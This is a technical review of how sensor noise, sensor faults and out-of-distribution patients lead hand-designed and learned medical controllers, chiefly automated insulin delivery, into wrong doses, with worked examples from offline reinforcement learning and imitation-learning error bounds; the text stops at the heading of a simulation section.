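# Out-of-distribution inputs and sensor noise as causes of failure in medical AI controllers

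## What a medical controller does and how its inputs go wrong

A medical controller is software that turns readings from a patient's sensors into treatment settings, such as a dose of insulin, the rate of an anaesthetic drug or the share of oxygen in a ventilator's gas. A device may apply the setting immediately, or a clinician may see it first as a recommendation. For most controllers now used in hospitals and homes, engineers wrote the rule that converts readings into settings by hand. For a learned controller, engineers fitted the rule to past examples, or a program found it by trial and error in a simulator. Either kind can fail when a sensor misreports the patient's condition or when the patient is in a state that the design or training never covered. The software will usually still produce a setting in these cases.

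The best-studied case is insulin dosing. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, a hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little leaves glucose high and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL), which when severe can cause seizures and loss of consciousness. The right dose changes with meals, exercise and illness.

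### The closed loop

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides a closed-loop device into a sensor that measures something in the patient, an algorithm that compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator that delivers the treatment. The patient is part of the loop, because the treatment changes the body, the sensor measures the change, and the algorithm uses the new reading to set the next treatment.

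In automated insulin delivery (AID), the sensor is a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), which sits under the skin and estimates blood glucose every few minutes, and the actuator is an insulin pump. If the target is 110 mg/dL and the CGM reads 180 and rising, the algorithm raises the pump's rate or adds a small extra dose, then recalculates when the next reading arrives. Marketed systems commonly recalculate every five minutes and predict glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026, *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*).

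Two delays make glucose hard to control. The CGM measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which trails the glucose in the blood. Insulin also takes time to work. It starts to act 10 to 15 minutes after delivery and peaks at one to two hours, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026). A system that delivers only insulin can stop the pump, but it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Insulin given on a false reading at eight in the evening may be near its peak at ten. The delays also explain why nearly all current systems are "hybrid", meaning that users must enter the carbohydrate in each meal. The exception is the iLet Bionic Pancreas, whose users still give a rough description of the meal.

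Other treatments use the same loop. In anaesthesia, a controller can adjust the drug propofol to keep the bispectral index (BIS) near a target. A monitor computes this score, which runs from 0 to 100, from brain waves at the forehead. The system in *Chronic Alcoholism and Propofol Demand* (2025) aimed for a score near 60 and updated its brain-wave data every five seconds. *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury* (2025) describes INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilator mode that uses exhaled carbon dioxide to set the volume of breathing and readings from a pulse oximeter on the skin to set the oxygen supply. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) covers blood-pressure controllers, which raise and lower the flow of a vasopressor, a drug that tightens blood vessels. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's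 Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) explains how an implant changes its stimulation when a brain rhythm linked to slowed movement crosses one or two preset thresholds.

### Controllers that engineers design by hand

A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller works from the error alone, that is, from the gap $e(t)$ between the measured glucose and the target:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

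Here $u(t)$ is the insulin rate. The first term grows with the present error, the second with the error summed over time, and the third with how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants. If the reading is 180 mg/dL, the target is 110, and glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute, the first term responds to the gap of 70, the second to how long glucose has been above target, and the third to the rise. The formula contains no model of the patient's body, which makes PID easy to inspect but means it can act only after glucose has begun to move.

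Model predictive control (MPC) adds a model of the patient, a set of equations for how insulin and food move glucose. At each reading the software tries out possible sequences of doses on the model and picks the one with the lowest cost. A typical cost is

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(\hat g_k - g^*)^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(u_k - u_b)^2$$

where $\hat g_k$ is the glucose that the model predicts $k$ steps ahead, $g^*$ is the target, $u_k$ is the dose at each step, $u_b$ is the usual background dose, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise departures from it. The pump delivers only the first dose of the winning sequence. Five minutes later the whole calculation runs again.

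Planning ahead seems to improve glucose control. In a randomised crossover trial that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues review, participants spent 74.4% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual definition of time in range, on a personalised MPC, compared with 63.7% on PID. After an unannounced 65-gram meal, glucose was 181 mg/dL with MPC and 220 mg/dL with PID, and time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly. But MPC depends on its model, and its plan no longer suits the person when the equations stop matching their actual insulin sensitivity, meals or activity.

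Fuzzy logic controllers, a smaller family, turn clinicians' rules of thumb ("if glucose is high and rising fast, give much more insulin") into graded calculations. Threshold rules are even simpler, switching a treatment on at one value and off at another.

### Controllers that come from data

The simplest way to build a learned controller is to train it to copy an existing one. Engineers run the existing controller, perhaps an MPC, through many situations, record each input with the dose that followed, and fit a neural network to the pairs. The network can then give nearly the same doses with much less computation, which is useful in a small battery-powered device. But the recordings cover only some situations, and in others there is no guarantee that the network's doses will be close to the original controller's.

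Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no controller to copy. A program tries doses on virtual patients, which are sets of parameters that make a physiological simulator behave like one person or another. After each dose it receives a numerical reward, for instance a point for every five minutes in range and a heavy penalty for a low. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to an action, so as to raise the expected total

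$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The total is what matters, because a dose that flattens a peak now may cause a low two hours later. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (2026) makes the same case for RL in drug dosing generally, treating it as a chain of linked choices. In offline RL the program never tries anything: it learns from a fixed set of past records. One ventilator policy in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* (2025) came from more than 26,000 hospital cases, and its developers judged it on other past cases.

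Conventional designs dominate routine care in 2026. Among marketed insulin systems, Galeano and colleagues list CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ as MPC, MiniMed 780G as PID and MD-Logic as fuzzy logic. Many systems combine a predictive model with fixed safety rules. Some are harder to classify as conventional or learned. Diabeloop, which makes DBLG1 and its successor DBLG2, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, advertises "self-learning" algorithms. A controller with that label could still be MPC if the software tunes a hand-designed controller to its user, which is a much smaller step than learning the whole rule. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much it learns.

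Controllers outside diabetes vary in how established they are. *Freezing of Gait in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) reports that the FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive brain stimulation in February 2025. Researchers have tested automated ventilation in 51 randomised trials, and *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* (2026) describes its performance as comparable to that of expert clinicians. Closed-loop anaesthesia still requires an anaesthetist's supervision, according to *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (2026). Most experience with automatic blood-pressure control comes from clinical studies.

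Learned controllers are at an earlier stage. Neural-network insulin controllers have reached small trials in people, while most RL policies exist only in simulators or in analyses of old hospital records. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested an anaesthesia system that combines fuzzy rules with neural networks. The study compared the system's recommendations with what anaesthetists had done for 1,008 past patients and did not use the system to treat anyone.

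### Inputs unlike the training data

As a working definition, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one so unlike the training data that the training gives no reason to trust the output. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have never agreed on a precise definition. They write about drones and robot arms, but their vocabulary also applies to medicine.

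A learned glucose model might use $x$, the last few hours of readings and doses, to predict $y$, the glucose half an hour later. The training examples follow some joint distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, and data from the patients who later use the device follow another, $P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. A lasting difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and it can take several forms.

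In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, someone who eats large meals late at night will produce steep night-time climbs that were rare in training, but a given climb with a given dose still leads to the same glucose as before. In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Lows might be more common in a new group of patients, for instance, though the readings before each low look the same. Concept shift, in which $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes, is the worst of the three. When a person starts a course of steroids, which weaken the effect of insulin, the same readings with the same dose end at a higher glucose, even though $x$ may look normal.

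A model can also fail without a distribution shift. Even if $P_{\text{test}}$ equals $P_{\text{train}}$, the training set may hold too few examples of a rare input for the model to do well on it. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend asking which inputs a particular model can handle, as well as whether the population has changed.

The most obvious medical source of unfamiliar inputs is a patient unlike those in the training data. Adults over 65 are markedly underrepresented in the main AID trials, which often excluded people with frailty or cognitive impairment. Galeano and colleagues note that muscle loss and poor nutrition can make insulin sensitivity less predictable in these people. Training on data from such trials would give a controller little basis for dosing insulin in a frail 85-year-old.

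The same patient can also change. FDA asks manufacturers to consider disease progression, shifts in sensitivity to the treatment, daily rhythms and the effects of other drugs. An unannounced meal also makes glucose rise with no recorded carbohydrate to explain it. Even when a meal is announced, fat and protein may delay and prolong the rise in ways that a carbohydrate count does not capture. Exercise is even harder to account for because its effect depends on the type, intensity and timing of the activity and on how much insulin is already at work.

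The equipment can also change while the patient stays the same. A pump maker may buy its CGM from another company, and the FDA advises manufacturers to watch for changes in such third-party parts. A new sensor model might lag less than the old one or read a few per cent higher. The patterns a network learned from the old sensor would then no longer match the new readings.

Hand-designed controllers have no training data, so strictly speaking nothing can be out of distribution for them. But each of these events can also make an MPC's equations or a PID's constants a poor fit for the patient.

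### Readings that misreport the patient

Sensor noise is random error around the true value, while a sensor fault is structured error, such as readings that stay too high for hours or that drop and then recover.

Accuracy figures usually combine the two. The standard measure for CGMs is the mean absolute relative difference, the average percentage gap between the sensor and a reference blood measurement. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) cites a home comparison of two sensors of that period, which scored 12.2% and 19.9%. At a true glucose of 100, an error of 12% means a reading of 88 or 112. The review treats errors of about that size as acceptable for closed-loop control and focuses on the large errors that an average hides. It defines a large error as a gap of 40% or more, which at a true 100 means a reading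 of 60 or below, or 140 or above. The sensors were also less accurate during hypoglycaemia, when accuracy matters most.

Noise is especially harmful to a controller that reacts to trends. If each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, the error in the difference between two successive readings has a standard deviation of about 14 mg/dL. When readings are five minutes apart, an error of that size creates a false trend of 2.8 mg/dL per minute, which is more than the true climb of 2 in the PID example. Real CGM errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so the actual figure is lower. Makers can also smooth the signal, but this adds delay.

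DIVA, a clinical system for controlling blood pressure, used conventional rules to choose between two drugs based on blood pressure and heart rate. Its successor, ADIVA, added rules that sped up or slowed down each dose according to the pressure trend. Control was worse with ADIVA, with a typical gap between actual and target pressure of 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for DIVA. Felippe and colleagues attribute this to ADIVA responding to trends in a noisy finger-cuff signal. The results fit that explanation, but comparing two whole systems cannot isolate the cause.

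Faults come in several types:

- **Bias** is a constant offset. In a CGM that needs calibrating, it can come from an inaccurate finger-stick measurement, or from calibrating while glucose is changing fast.
- **Drift** is an offset that grows or shrinks. Material from the body builds up on a glucose sensor and can weaken its output over days. Inflammation after insertion also disturbs the first hours, and Blauw and colleagues report waiting more than twelve hours for some new sensors to settle.
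- **Dropout** is a missing reading. Software that fills the gap by repeating the last value does little harm for a few minutes, but over a long gap it doses on stale information.
- **Artefacts** are disturbances from outside the quantity of interest. Pressure on a CGM, usually from sleeping on it, can pull its readings down for 15 to 30 minutes; users call this a compression low. Shivering upset the arm-cuff readings of one early blood-pressure controller, and monitoring failures, mostly of this kind, forced its operators to interrupt it in 7 of 60 patients. In adaptive brain stimulation, electrical signals from the heart or from movement can leak into the recorded rhythm and falsely trigger the device.

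Delay is a separate matter, because a CGM in perfect order still lags behind the blood.

Many sensors also measure a stand-in for what the controller is supposed to control. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in arterial blood from light passing through the skin. BIS estimates the depth of anaesthesia from brain waves, and *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) warns that ketamine and some other drugs alter those waves without a matching change in sedation. Giving ketamine therefore puts the patient in a new state and also makes BIS an unreliable measure of that state.

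Clinicians correct for much of this automatically. An anaesthetist who sees the BIS jump while the surgeon is using an electric cautery knife will probably wait. Chen and colleagues gave their system the monitor's data with no filtering or artefact rejection, reasoning that clinicians also work from the raw display. But clinicians can also see when the knife is in use.

### Unfamiliar inputs and false inputs

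The two problems overlap but call for different checks. Suppose a CGM correctly reports a glucose of 40 mg/dL. The reading is urgent, but it may also be very rare in the training data, because people and devices act to prevent such lows. A detector for unfamiliar inputs could flag it, and a crude range check could reject it as implausible. If the controller then treated the reading as lost, it might fall back to the user's preset insulin rate, as Blauw and colleagues suggest for lost readings. But a person at 40 mg/dL needs sugar and, for the moment, no more insulin.

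Now suppose the person is asleep with a true glucose of 120, lying on the sensor, and the CGM reports 65. The reading passes a range check, and a detector is unlikely to flag it because any large training set contains many 65s. Yet it is wrong by almost half, and the controller will cut insulin to treat a low that does not exist. Other evidence could expose the error, such as an unusually abrupt fall in the trace, a finger-stick test or a second sensor. Averaging two sensors reduces large errors, but it can also mix a bad reading into a good one.

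A glucose reading that jumps from 110 to 210 mg/dL in five minutes is both false and out of distribution. A rise of 20 mg/dL a minute is far faster than glucose climbs after a meal, and a clean training set would contain nothing like it. A simple limit on the rate of change is enough to catch it, and Felippe and colleagues include such a limit among the minimum checks for a blood-pressure control loop.

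No single check handles all three readings. The limit on the rate of change stops the jump but accepts the false 65 if the readings fall to it gradually. The detector for unfamiliar inputs also accepts the false 65, but raises an alarm at the true 40. All of the checks can miss the problem in the person on steroids, whose readings are accurate and ordinary but whose dose is too small because the body no longer responds to insulin as it did. The first sign may be that glucose keeps ending up higher than the model predicted, and with insulin that can take an hour or more to show.

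## Theory: how a wrong input becomes a wrong treatment

A wrong input can lead to a wrong treatment in at least three ways. A learned controller may badly overestimate how well an untried dose would work. An early mistake may move the patient into conditions where the controller makes more mistakes. A false reading can produce the wrong dose even when the dosing rule is good. The first two problems mainly concern learned controllers, while false readings affect hand-designed ones just as much.

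### Overestimating doses that nobody tried

Many RL methods estimate a value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. For an insulin controller, the state might be the last few hours of readings and doses, and the action is the next dose. After each step the program moves its estimate some way towards a new target:

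$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\eta$ is the step size. After training, the policy selects the dose with the highest estimated value.

Suppose the true value of a dose $d$ in some state is $-(d-2)^2$, so the best dose is 2 units, and the records contain only doses of 0 and 1. The straight line through the values at those two doses is $3d-4$.

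| Dose (units) | In the records | True value | Value on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | no | −1 | 5 |
| 4 | no | −4 | 8 |
| 5 | no | −9 | 11 |

The line fits the records perfectly. If the pump allows up to 5 units, the policy picks 5, which is the worst dose in the table. A neural network can fit curves as well as lines, but where it has no data, nothing ensures the curve has the right shape.

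The errors don't have to be biased upwards for this to happen. If ten untried doses all have a true value of 0, and their estimates are off by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5, because taking the maximum favours the dose with the largest upward error. The update rule then passes the overestimate back to any earlier dose that leads to this state. In the example, that earlier dose gets credit for nearly 11, although the best achievable value in the state is 0.

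Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error and showed its effects. They trained two copies of a standard RL algorithm side by side on the same data from a simulated hopping robot, but only one copy chose the robot's actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the algorithm learned from a million steps recorded from an expert policy. It soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

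A program that can try out its own actions will usually correct such errors. It gives the 5 units, receives a reward of −9, and lowers its estimate. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a patient those 5 units would be an overdose. Offline RL avoids that risk by learning only from records, so it cannot test the wrong estimate and correct it.

### Three remedies: BCQ, CQL and TD3-BC

Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, tested three of the best-known methods for keeping a policy close to its data. They ran the tests on virtual patients, and some included faulty sensor readings.

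Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in the same paper, restricts which actions the policy can choose. In its simplest form, the maximum in the update rule covers only actions that appear in the records for that state. The policy in the example would then choose 1 unit, the better of the two recorded doses. Real states rarely repeat exactly, so the full method trains one network to generate doses like those recorded in similar states. A second network adjusts each dose within a small range, and the policy picks the candidate with the highest value. BCQ copies the records if there is only one candidate and no adjustment, but it becomes ordinary Q-learning, with the original problem, if the number of candidates and the range of adjustment are unlimited.

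Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the choice of action open and changes the estimates. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Zhou and colleagues train the value estimate to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of records and $\mu$ favours actions that currently look good. The bracket after $\alpha$ lowers the value of tempting actions and raises the value of recorded ones, and the last term is the usual fit to the data. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value in any recorded state will, with high probability, be no higher than its true value.

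The hard part is choosing $\alpha$. Suppose we use the straight line again and apply the whole penalty to the 5-unit dose. At $\alpha=0.1$, the slope drops from 3 to 1.2, and the policy still picks 5 units. At $\alpha=0.2$, the slope becomes −0.6 and the policy picks 0, which is worse than the 1 unit already in the records. A neural network can lower its estimate at 5 units without changing all its other estimates, so the real method is less crude than this example, but too large an $\alpha$ can still make the policy reject a good dose.

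TD3-BC starts from an existing RL algorithm called TD3 and adds behaviour cloning, which means training the policy to copy recorded actions. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

The squared term penalises departures from the recorded dose, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the value estimate relative to that penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this balance as the central trade-off of offline RL.

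If doses of 0 and 1 are equally common in the example, the formula gives a dose of $0.5+1.5\lambda$. Fujimoto and Gu set $\lambda$ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the value estimates, which is also 2.5 here. So $\lambda$ is 1 and the policy gives 2 units, which happens to be the best dose. If the true value had started to fall just after 1 unit, the records would have looked the same and the policy would still have given 2.

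### When the recorded care was poor

All three methods rely on the records, so bad recorded decisions limit how well they can perform. This is clearest with BCQ. If every clinician in the data gave too little insulin, BCQ's candidate doses will all be too small. TD3-BC penalizes each step away from the bad doses, and CQL lowers its value estimates for the better doses because nobody gave them.

Tests on simulated robots give some idea of the size of the problem. The usual benchmark scores a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. When Fujimoto and Gu trained on data from random behaviour, TD3-BC scored 10, 11 and 1 on three robots, and CQL scored little better, at 22, 11 and 3. When the data mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, TD3-BC scored between 98 and 112. Clinics don't dose at random, so these results are extremes.

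Mixed care is less of a problem than uniformly poor care. On data that mixed random and expert behaviour, Kumar and colleagues report CQL scores of 91 to 111, while plain copying scored at most 10. BCQ likewise beat a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time. Both methods can learn good decisions if the records contain enough of them. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's results worsened on two robots as the share of random data grew.

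Consistently good care can also produce poor training data. An ordinary RL algorithm with no safeguard scored 30.5 when trained on one robot's random data and −1.9 when trained on the same robot's expert data. Random behaviour covers many actions, whereas an expert's records contain little evidence about what happens when someone acts differently. Similarly, a hospital where everyone follows the same protocol may have records of sensible doses and almost no evidence about the alternatives.

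### Why an unfamiliar patient remains a problem

BCQ, CQL and TD3-BC all address unfamiliar actions in familiar states. CQL applies its penalty only in recorded states, and TD3-BC compares its policy with the recorded dose only in those states. Kumar and colleagues state that training never uses the value of a state outside the records, but the policy may encounter such states once it is in use.

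Suppose the records come from adults in whom one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and 2 units is a common correction. The controller then treats a small child in whom one unit lowers glucose by 200 mg/dL. Keeping the controller close to recorded doses would not rule out a 2-unit dose, which could be a fatal overdose for this child. The proof behind BCQ does not help either. It guarantees that the policy will do at least as well as the recorded one if the starting state is in the records and each action has a single, certain result. Patients do not react so predictably, and a new patient may start in a state that is not in the records.

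Fujimoto and Gu also noticed that policies trained offline were erratic. A policy with a good average score could do very badly in one of ten test runs, which rarely happened with policies trained by interacting with their environment. They suspect that the offline policies generalise poorly to states missing from the data, though they did not test this directly. An average score hides the worst run, which matters a great deal for a medical controller.

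### How one mistake leads to the next

In a closed loop, each dose affects the patient's next state. Suppose a neural network is trained to copy an MPC, using recordings in which the MPC nearly always kept glucose between 80 and 200 mg/dL. The network then gives one unit of insulin too much, and glucose falls to 60 mg/dL. The MPC would stop the insulin at this point, but the recordings contain few examples of it doing so because it rarely let glucose get that low. The network may keep delivering insulin and push glucose even lower, into a range where the recordings contain even fewer examples.

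Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Their bound is

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ is the expert (here the MPC), $\hat\pi$ is the copy, and $\varepsilon$ is the copy's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits.

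Until their first disagreement, the copy and the expert pass through the same states, so the chance that they ever disagree is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a disagreement, the copy could be in any state, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at each remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

An insulin controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. Suppose the copy disagrees with the MPC once in 1,000 steps, and we count the steps with glucose out of range. If mistakes had no after-effects, they would add about 0.3 out-of-range steps a day. The bound allows up to 83 a day and 21 in half a day, so doubling the time quadruples the bound. The number of extra out-of-range steps can't exceed the total number of steps, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller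 of $T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. At an error rate of about 0.35%, the limit reaches all 288 steps.

The bound assumes that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, that the patient responds to treatment as the patients in the recordings did, and that the error rate is measured on the expert's states. A developer who tests on held-out recordings would measure it on those states. Because such a test leaves out the states that the copy's own mistakes create, Sinha and colleagues want engineers to judge a learned component inside its feedback loop.

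The bound is a worst case, but mistakes sometimes compound nearly that badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. By the paper's formula for that problem, an error rate of 0.1% would lead to about 35 mistakes in 288 steps.

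The limit on the extra cost is much lower if the system can recover from errors. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to time. If one wrong dose can spoil an hour, or 12 steps, the limit for the day falls from 83 steps to about 3.5. But $\varepsilon$ now has to be the error rate in the states that the copy itself reaches. To keep that rate low, the same paper proposes an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the copy, has the expert give the correct action for each state it reached, adds these answers to the training data and repeats.

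DAgger suits a network that copies an MPC, because the MPC can compute a dose for any state in a simulator. Old hospital records cannot supply doses for states they do not contain. Even a perfect controller would recover slowly from an excess dose of insulin, because it has to wait for the insulin to wear off.

### Whether compounding is inevitable

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a copy's shortfall in reward relative to the expert can grow in proportion to the number of steps, rather than to its square, when the copy is trained with the logarithmic loss. This loss heavily penalises the copy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. The result requires that the expert always choose the same action in the same state, that the copy use the same rule at every step, and that the set of policies the copy can represent include the expert's.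 In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall as a fraction of the total reward did not grow with the length of the task.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that guarantees of this kind need the copy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A network can do this when it chooses among a few options, but a dose can take any value, and 1.49 units is not an exact match for the expert's 1.50. They prove that when actions are continuous, the copy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away on their own, and both policies are smooth. The result also covers offline RL.

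The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, whose recordings are so similar that the learner can't tell which system they came from. A correction that stabilises one system destabilises the other. A close copy of the expert will therefore destabilise one of the two systems, causing small errors to compound.

This too is a worst case, and nobody has shown that glucose control has the same structure. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that plain copying works if the expert steadies the system and its recorded states are spread widely enough. A developer can arrange for that spread in a simulator by disturbing the virtual patients. Measurements on learned robot policies suggest that the effort is worthwhile. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) injected errors into the policies' actions and found few states in which the errors clearly died away and many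 in which they grew. It recommends training recovery explicitly, because copying alone does not reliably produce it.

All these results assume that the patient responds as the patients in training did. A patient who responds differently may enter states that never occurred in training. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that even unlimited training data cannot determine what the expert would do in such states. They propose a controller that keeps several policies consistent with the training data, acts while they agree, and stops at the first disagreement.

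The method needs recordings of the expert at work in the new setting, but they can leave out the expert's actions. One of the paper's examples is sepsis treatment, where a policy moves from a fully instrumented intensive care unit to a place where exact doses are not available.

The method's guarantee is of limited use for a medical controller because it covers losses only until the controller stops. A person with diabetes still needs insulin afterwards, so safety depends on what the device does next. The method would also probably miss the patient on steroids from the previous section. That patient's readings look ordinary, so all the alternative policies could output the same dose, even though it is now too small.

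### Noise in the trend

A controller with an excellent dosing rule can still give the wrong dose because it acts on the sensor reading and has no access to the true glucose level. Emerson and colleagues therefore treat insulin dosing as a partially observable problem, in which the program chooses a dose from a noisy measurement and some history.

The false trends that noise creates grow when software extends them into the future. A simple 30-minute forecast takes the latest reading and adds six times the change since the reading five minutes before:

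$$\hat g_{t+30}=g_t+6\,(g_t-g_{t-5})$$

Suppose each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL, which would be good for a CGM. The difference between two readings then has an error of $5\sqrt2$, or about 7 mg/dL. The forecast multiplies this difference by six, which raises the error to about 42 mg/dL. Including the latest reading's own error brings the forecast's total error to about 46 mg/dL. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the trend error alone corresponds to about 0.85 units.

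Errors that persist from one reading to the next mostly cancel in the subtraction. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring errors, the trend error shrinks from 42 to about 13 mg/dL. Averaging readings to estimate the level, however, no longer helps much. The mean of six readings is off by about 2 mg/dL if their errors are independent. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours and fades by the same factor at each further step, the mean is off by about 4.5 mg/dL, hardly better than a single reading.

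A developer can also fit a line through more readings. If the noise is independent, seven readings spread over half an hour reduce the trend error to about 6 mg/dL. But the slope then reflects the trend at the middle of that half-hour, 15 minutes ago, and the sensor already lags behind blood glucose. The same trade-off applies to PID controllers. The PID controller that Emerson and colleagues used for comparison calculates its trend from two successive readings, so any noise in the difference between them directly affects the dose.

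Symmetrical noise in the readings can also cause lopsided errors in insulin delivery, because the pump can add insulin up to its limits when the forecast is too high but can only reduce delivery to zero when it is too low. If a person is exactly at target and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 46 mg/dL, a controller that fully corrects every upward error adds an average of about 0.37 unneeded units per decision. The background insulin it can withhold in five minutes is typically less than a tenth of a unit. Controllers subtract insulin that is still active before adding more, which keeps the excess from building up every five minutes.

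### A false high and a false low

Suppose a person's true glucose is 110 mg/dL, which is also the target, and the CGM reads 190. With one unit lowering glucose by 50, a controller that corrects the full difference gives

$$\frac{190-110}{50}=1.6\ \text{units}$$

and true glucose heads for $110-80=30$ mg/dL.

The fall in glucose takes hours. Emerson and colleagues' controllers assume that the effect of insulin fades evenly over four hours. Under this simplification, true glucose would be 90 after one hour, 70 after two and 50 after three. If the sensor recovers after half an hour, about 1.4 of the 1.6 units have yet to act. The controller can stop the background insulin, but at a rate of 0.75 units an hour it would need about two hours to withhold as much as it wrongly gave, and the effect of stopping is also delayed. Food can raise glucose faster, as can glucagon, a second hormone that some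 experimental pumps carry.

If the sensor does not recover, the feedback loop makes the outcome worse. A reading that stays 80 too high falls from 190 to 110 as true glucose falls from 110 to 30, so the correction appears to have worked perfectly. In general, if a sensor reads too high by a constant amount $b$, a controller that brings the reading to the target $g^*$ holds true glucose at $g^*-b$. This would hardly matter for an offset of 10 but could be fatal for one of 80.

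Now suppose the same person is asleep with glucose at 110 mg/dL, and a compression low makes the controller stop insulin for an hour, withholding 0.75 units. That insulin would have lowered glucose by $0.75\times50$, or about 38 mg/dL, so glucose ends up near 148 instead of 110, still within range. Once the reading recovers, the controller can give the missing insulin.

The false high is more dangerous because it adds a drug that nobody can take back, and because glucose can safely rise further than it can fall. A drop of 80 from 110 brings a risk of seizures, while a rise of 80 leads only to 190. Emerson and colleagues' training reward reflects this. It penalises a glucose of 148 by about 0.2 points, 300 by about 30, and 30 by about 129.

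A false low glucose reading causes harm more slowly. Each additional hour without the usual 0.75 units of insulin raises glucose by roughly 38 mg/dL, so only a long or repeated fault pushes it very high, and ketoacidosis becomes a danger if the insulin stays off. Which error leads to too much drug depends on the treatment. A blood-pressure controller responds to a false low by adding a vasopressor, so a false low leads to too much drug in that case.

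These calculations describe a controller that follows a known formula. A learned controller's training data may not include a trace that stays at 110 for an hour and then jumps to 190 with no meal, particularly if it trained on clean simulated readings. The false reading is then also an out-of-distribution input, and the controller might respond with 1.6 units, nothing, or the largest dose the pump allows.

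## Simulation: controllers given patients they were not trained on

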